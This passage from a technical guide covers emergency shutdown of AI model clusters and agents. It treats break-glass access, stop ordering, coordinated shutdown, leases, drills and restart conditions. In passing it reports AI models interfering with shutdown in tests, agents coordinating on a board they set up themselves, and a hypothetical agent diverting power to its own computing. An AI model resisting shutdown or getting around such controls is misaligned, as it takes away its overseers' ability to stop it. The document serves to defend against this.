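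In *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, Meta engineers Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) describe another recovery in which the order of steps mattered. A faulty update made a scheduler stop running jobs, including a data store that the scheduler itself needed. Staff couldn't reverse the update in the normal way because the scheduler was down, so they started the scheduler in a temporary container with the faulty code disabled. They then reversed the update through the normal system and only after that removed the container.

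The scheduler also began restarting all the affected jobs as soon as it recovered. Meta wanted this, but an operator who regains control of a cluster during an emergency stop should expect the scheduler to restart the model.

For each manual change, the emergency log should record:

- the old and new settings, the time and the person responsible;
- every program that could reverse the change, and how staff paused it;
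- the permanent change that will replace the manual one;
- who may lift the stop.

Staff need to read this log while single sign-on is down, so at least one copy should be on paper or with an outside service. If the Git repository uses the same sign-in system, the permanent change has to wait until single sign-on is restored, and the manual holds have to last until the change is made.

### The procedure for the example deployment

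Suppose the company's identity provider is down when it decides to stop the model. Its two clusters are in separate AWS accounts.

1. The on-call engineer confirms that the main and standby sign-in systems have both failed, declares an emergency by phone and starts a paper log.
2. The engineer takes a hardware key from the safe while calling the approvers. If nobody answers within five minutes, the engineer may use the stop-only role alone.
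3. At the secure workstation, the engineer connects through a mobile network, signs in to the emergency AWS account and switches to the prepared role in each cluster's account.
4. In both clusters, the engineer pauses Git synchronisation, blocks new pods and sets the number of copies to zero. If an API server doesn't respond, the engineer uses AWS to set the size limits for that cluster's GPU machines to zero.
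5. The engineer logs every change. A colleague checks that the servers have ended and watches both clusters for longer than the slowest automatic check.
6. Once normal sign-in works, two people approve a change that sets both counts to zero in Git and makes the Git tool enforce them. Staff then resume synchronisation and confirm that both clusters stay off.
7. Staff end the emergency sessions, return the key and replace any exposed password. Someone who didn't take part compares the AWS and Kubernetes logs with the paper one.

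## How should the layers be combined into one emergency stop?

An operator who has regained access still needs a plan that covers every layer, because stopping one layer leaves something running at another. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency about a workshop on AI incidents, lists updating the agency's general guide to security incidents as future work. For now a company has to design its own plan, and the rules for emergency stops on factory machines are a good place to start.

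### The rules for factory machines

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stop buttons on machines. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. After a stop, start commands must have no effect until somebody deliberately resets the button, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

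A worker should also be able to press the button without first considering what will happen. The designers therefore have to plan how the machine will stop without creating new hazards or needing further help from the worker. According to the standard, this may require a predetermined shutdown sequence.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a note from the motor-drive maker Kollmorgen, summarises them. The last column gives each category's nearest equivalent on a cluster.

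| Category | On a machine | On a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Cut the power, or kill the servers with no grace period |
| 1 | The motors stop under control, then lose power | Give the servers 30 seconds to finish, then kill them |
| 2 | The motors stop under control and keep their power | Refuse requests but leave the weights in GPU memory |

A clause quoted in a manual from the motor maker JVL requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. By analogy, refusing users' requests while the servers stay loaded would not count as an emergency stop.

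### Which rules carry over to a cluster

The single action carries over well, because one command can start a prepared script that acts on both clusters, the token issuer and the cloud accounts together. However, the operator still has to sign in first.

Cutting a machine's electricity stops all its motors, whatever its controls are doing, so the emergency stop takes priority over every other function. In a cluster, only cutting the power stops everything at once. If the company leaves the power on, it has to give the emergency stop priority by pausing or blocking each program that could restore the service.

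ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes IEC 60204-1, under which a reset shall not restart the machinery "but only permit restarting". On a cluster, lifting a block on new pods meets this rule only if the operator has already set the desired pod count to zero.

The hardest rule to meet is that nobody should need to consider the effects before pressing the button. Each emergency stop button on a machine stops a predetermined section of the machinery, called its "span of control". But the operator of a model may not know which hospitals depend on it or what its agents have left half finished. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to list their agents' identities and keys in advance. He also advises preparing a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. This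 preparation lets them do most of the thinking before an emergency, but not all of it.

ISO also warns that an emergency stop can't be relied on to prevent an unexpected start. People who work on machines use other measures for that, such as a padlock on the power switch. A cluster normally restarts stopped workloads automatically, so its emergency stop has to include a lock that prevents restarts.

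### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Switching off a chemical plant is not enough to stop it safely. Perez explains that its equipment holds hot, pressurised or reacting material, and that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and separate safety equipment backs them up by closing valves when a sensor's reading crosses a threshold. When a US federal court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, the court must let the employer shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

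Killing a model server loses only the answers it was computing, so a category 0 stop is usually acceptable for the server itself, provided that nobody's safety depends on those answers.

Agents are more like the chemical plant. When the stop comes, an agent may have cancelled a patient's old prescription without yet issuing the new one, or opened a firewall for a repair it hasn't finished. Category 1 suits this work better. The agent's program gets a short, fixed time to finish or reverse the current step, and then loses its access whether or not it has finished. Without the deadline, a misbehaving agent could put off its own shutdown by never finishing.

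Attackers may also target the equipment that performs the stop. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The attackers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so they must not have access to the controls that stop them. In the example deployment, neither the model servers nor the agents should hold any credential that allows changes to the stop script, the Git repository or the admission rules.

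### Coordinated shutdown

Stopping an agent can set off new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops. Lu proposes a "coordinated shutdown" for such cases when companies test AI agents, and most of the proposal would also suit a public service.

The system keeps a record of the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions that work uses. When a stop begins, a shutdown controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before it stops an agent, it disables any task that would start if that agent went silent. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controller. The shutdown also covers agents that were only helping to run the test, because they may misbehave too.

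Lu's proposal also covers work that resumes outside the orchestrator's control. An agent can leave behind saved instructions, shared memory or changed settings, and another agent that reads them may continue the work. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves, according to an investigation that Perez cites. If an operator stopped such agents but gave new ones access to the same board, the new agents could continue the old plans. The operator therefore has to lock shared stores like this one as well as stop the processes.

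An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The software that carried out the shutdown must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, the check runs after the stop so that it doesn't cause a delay. Zhu and Wang's protocol, which has three verdicts, is a detailed version of such a check.

Lu describes a design but reports no trial of it. If the records are incomplete, the controller can't separate the agent's work from everyone else's, so it has to either leave some of the agent's work running or stop unrelated tasks. Even a complete shutdown may not undo a change the agent has already made to another organisation's systems.

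### A sequence for the example deployment

The sequence below assumes that the company runs the agents itself and has a script that acts on both clusters in parallel.

| Step | In the example | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend restoration | Pause the Git tool, the failover and automatic repair; disable tasks that the agents' silence would trigger | All of these react to the later steps |
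| 2. Block new work | Refuse new requests; add the admission rule; suspend scheduled jobs; pause the queue's worker | Otherwise new work starts while the old work ends |
| 3. Cut outside effects | Shut off the token issuer; disable the agents' accounts; hold accepted orders | Some tokens last another hour, so that hour should start early |
| 4. Stop processes | Set both counts to zero; suspend training; end the agents' programs | Nothing can replace them now |
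| 5. Isolate machines | Cordon the GPU nodes; block every connection except the link to the control plane | This contains anything step 4 missed, such as a program started outside Kubernetes |
| 6. Preserve evidence | Copy disks, queues and logs to a separate account | Fewer programs are left that could alter them |
| 7. Verify | Look for live processes, pending tasks and working credentials in both clusters | A check made earlier could miss a copy that came back |

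Step 7 must last longer than the slowest automatic check, which for some Git tools means an hour. To latch the stop, the company then sets both counts to zero in the repository and resumes synchronisation.

If a step fails, the emergency script should log the failure, continue with the next step and then retry the failed one. Most deployment scripts should halt at the first failure, but an emergency script that did so could leave the model running because the Git tool was slow to reply. If step 1 fails and step 4 succeeds, the service is at least off for a few minutes while somebody pauses the Git tool by hand.

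#### When to change the order

If an agent is moving money or attacking another company, the operator should start with step 3, cutting off the agent's effects on outside systems. A script reaches that step within seconds, but a person working by hand could spend several minutes on the first two steps while the harm continues. If someone is copying the model's weights to an outside system, the operator should isolate the machines first.

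Investigators may want to collect evidence before the stop, because step 4 erases whatever is in memory. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for companies that train and test advanced agents, lists collecting evidence before shutting down unwanted activity. Lu would let an expected failure continue inside a secure test environment so that staff can study it, but would stop it if it could affect real systems or people, if it exceeded the agreed limits, or if staff could no longer monitor it adequately.

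A public service rarely has such a secure environment around it. The company can create a rough one by isolating the machines, including those that run the agents, straight after step 3, then copying their memory and stopping the processes last. The model keeps computing during the copying, but its answers reach nobody. This order is reasonable for a suspected intrusion but a poor choice if the operator doubts that the isolation works.

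If a hospital depends on the model, a replacement has to take over before step 2, when the system starts refusing new requests. The company should set a time limit for the switchover, or a slow replacement could delay the stop indefinitely.

### How long does a stop take?

The longest time between the first harmful action and the last is the sum of four parts:

**total = detection + decision + action + longest remaining authority**

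Detection runs from the first harmful action to the alert. Decision runs from the alert to the order to stop. Action runs from the order until the operator has shut off every source of new copies and new credentials. The last part runs from then until no remaining process, credential or accepted task can have an effect. These expire in parallel, so the longest-lasting one sets the length of this part. In the example, the agents' one-hour tokens far outlast the servers' 30-second grace period.

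The table uses invented but plausible times, in minutes.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Remaining authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 10 | 15 | 3 | 60 | 88 |
| Decision authorised in advance | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 75 |
| Five-minute tokens | 10 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 33 |
| Both improvements | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| One-hour tokens and a forgotten 12-hour role session | 10 | 15 | 3 | 779 | 807 |

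A faster script that cuts the action time from 3 minutes to 1 saves only 2 of the 88 minutes, while shorter-lived tokens save 55. The last case adds the 12-hour AWS session that an agent could get in exchange for its token, which brings the total to almost 13 and a half hours. Denying the role access would remove most of that time.

These totals are upper limits. A service that checks each token with the issuer will reject a revoked one much sooner. Disconnecting the machines that run the agents also makes their tokens useless within seconds, unless somebody has copied a token elsewhere. But an email an agent has scheduled for next week counts as remaining authority until someone cancels it.

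In the two emergencies of 2026, people took longer to act than a one-hour token takes to expire. OpenAI began stopping the test runs more than five and a half hours after its alert of 19 July. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is now urging advance authorisation. For an AI company, this could mean agreeing beforehand which events allow the on-call engineer to run the script without asking. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a written policy that sets out the intended responses to defined scenarios, and software that can enforce it automatically.

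People don't always stop when a rule requires it. Perez cites an aviation study which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Software can stop an agent without waiting for a person to decide. Perez also describes a monitor that detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An agent may take those steps in less time than a person needs to read the alert, so the early warning is most useful if software can pause the agent automatically. The company then has to accept some unnecessary pauses.

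### Leases that halt a service unless renewed

A stop command works only if it arrives. A lease avoids this problem by letting a program run for a fixed period, after which the program halts unless it has renewed the lease. Perez describes a similar principle in process plants, where losing power or a control signal commonly puts the plant in its safe state.

In the example, a small program on each node could hold a 15-minute lease for the node's 4 copies and renew it every few seconds from a lease server outside both clusters. To stop the service, the operator would set the lease server to stop renewing leases. Every copy would halt within 15 minutes, even on a node that the control plane could no longer reach.

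The lease doesn't affect a test copy that somebody started without one, and it fails if the model server can tamper with the program that enforces it. Copies can also return once renewals resume, so the operator should set the number of copies to zero before then.

Leases can cause false stops, because a long enough outage of the lease server halts a healthy service. Suppose the lease server has *n* outages a year, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* minutes, so that short outages are common and long ones rare. The expected number of false stops a year for a lease of *L* minutes is then *n* × e^(−*L*/*m*). The table uses 6 outages a year, averaging 5 minutes.

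| Lease | Longest wait for a deliberate stop | Expected false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.2 a year |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 every 3 years |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 every 67 years |

The last figure is too optimistic, because real systems have more long outages than this formula assumes. In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, the first cluster took 80 minutes to recover after engineers found the cause. A lease server that failed for that long would halt the service under any of these leases.

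A second lease server would prevent many false stops if either server could renew leases. But the operator would then have to shut off both to stop the service, and an intruder who controlled one could keep it running. Leases make the most sense for agents that can do serious damage and that nobody needs urgently.

### What an unrehearsed stop can cost

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff had installed new software on seven of its eight trading servers, and old code on the eighth began to send unintended orders. The firm had no set procedure for such a failure, so engineers searched for the cause while trading continued. They removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers send unintended orders too.

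Knight's engineers tried to repair the system before they had stopped it. No AI was involved, but the same mistake would be easy to make with an AI system. Returning to an earlier version of a model is also a repair, and it can go wrong if nobody yet understands the fault. Operators can stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it. If Knight's losses built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have avoided almost 90% of them.

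#### Drills

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The cheapest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment firm that works with the intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system. The training organisation SANS asks companies whether they have practised for a week with two or more serious incidents. Tabletop exercises train staff to make decisions, but they can't reveal whether a controller will restart the model after a shutdown.

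For that, the company has to stop a real system. The second cluster in the example is a good choice because it normally serves no users. Staff could run the script there every few months and leave the cluster off for longer than the slowest automatic check. The first cluster would have no standby during the drill, so staff should choose a quiet period. They would also need to test the parts the two clusters share, such as the token issuer, with a separate set of test agents.

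Preparation may shorten the response. Perez recounts that in February 2026, people walked past a man trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, and publicity about the death may have helped as much as the campaign.

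#### Measuring success

The time until the last outside effect is a better measure of a stop than the time until the last pod ends. During a drill, test agents could write a harmless record to an outside server every ten seconds, using the same kinds of credentials as real agents. The time of the last record would show when the stop took effect.

Comparing that time with the calculated limit can reveal access that the company hasn't listed. If the limit for the drill is 63 minutes from the order to stop (3 for action and 60 for tokens) but records still arrive after 90 minutes, the agents have some other form of access.

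The company should also record how many copies restarted within a day, whether staff found a spare copy that the organisers had hidden under another name, and how long the replacement took to start serving the hospitals. A drill that reveals a surviving copy is useful, so managers shouldn't reward teams only for drills without faults.

### Fallbacks for services that depend on the model

A fallback could be an older model, another company's model, simpler software or people working by hand. SANS asks companies whether they could switch to computing capacity they control, without first going through a purchasing process, if a model provider refused their requests during an incident. The question matters as much to the hospital as to the company that runs the model.

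Keeping a small fallback ready doesn't have to be expensive. If hospitals account for a tenth of the example's traffic, they need about 4 model copies, which fit on one node with 8 GPUs. One spare node running an older model would add 10% to the first cluster's hardware.

The emergency stop could accidentally disable the fallback. The admission rule that blocks the model server's software would also block an older model that runs on it. A fallback that shared the agents' accounts would lose access in step 3. It is safer to give the fallback its own cluster and credentials, and to stop it separately if it turns out to have the same fault.

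The fallback should accept requests only from essential services on an approved list. Otherwise, a customer's agent that lost access to the main model could switch to the fallback and continue the task that caused the emergency.

Dependent services may also need a fallback after the stop. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that diverts power from desalination plants to its own computing. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their output takes days to recover, so a backup water supply would have to last that long.

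### Conditions for restart

Resetting the stop and restarting the service should be separate decisions, as they are for machinery. Lu requires checking the configuration and reviewing any saved state that the restarted system will reuse, which would include the agents' shared memory. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume.

The company in the example should therefore meet these conditions before it lifts the block:

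- staff can explain what went wrong and have tested a fix against it;
- the verifier has no unresolved findings;
- the longest-lived credential has expired or no longer works;
- investigators have copied the evidence they need;
- two people have approved the restart, at least one of whom isn't responsible for the service's revenue.

The first condition is the hardest to meet under commercial pressure. OpenAI hadn't met it when it resumed its tests on 7 July 2026.

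A staged restart limits the damage if the fix doesn't work.

| Stage | What runs | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; staff lift the block while both counts stay at zero | Both clusters stay empty for longer than the slowest automatic check |
| 2 | 1 copy, with no outside connections | The fix holds when staff repeat the original failure |
| 3 | 4 copies, for staff and a few customers | Monitoring shows nothing unusual for an agreed period |
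| 4 | 20 to 40 copies, for all users but no agents | The hospitals have moved back from the fallback |
| 5 | Agents, with new credentials | No service reports an attempt to use an old credential |

Stage 2 runs a single copy, but the autoscaler can raise the count to its minimum of 20. Staff have to lower that minimum to 1 in the Git repository before stage 2 and keep the maximum low until stage 4. Agents come last because their actions are the hardest to undo. The stop script must be ready to run again before stage 2 begins, in case the fix fails.
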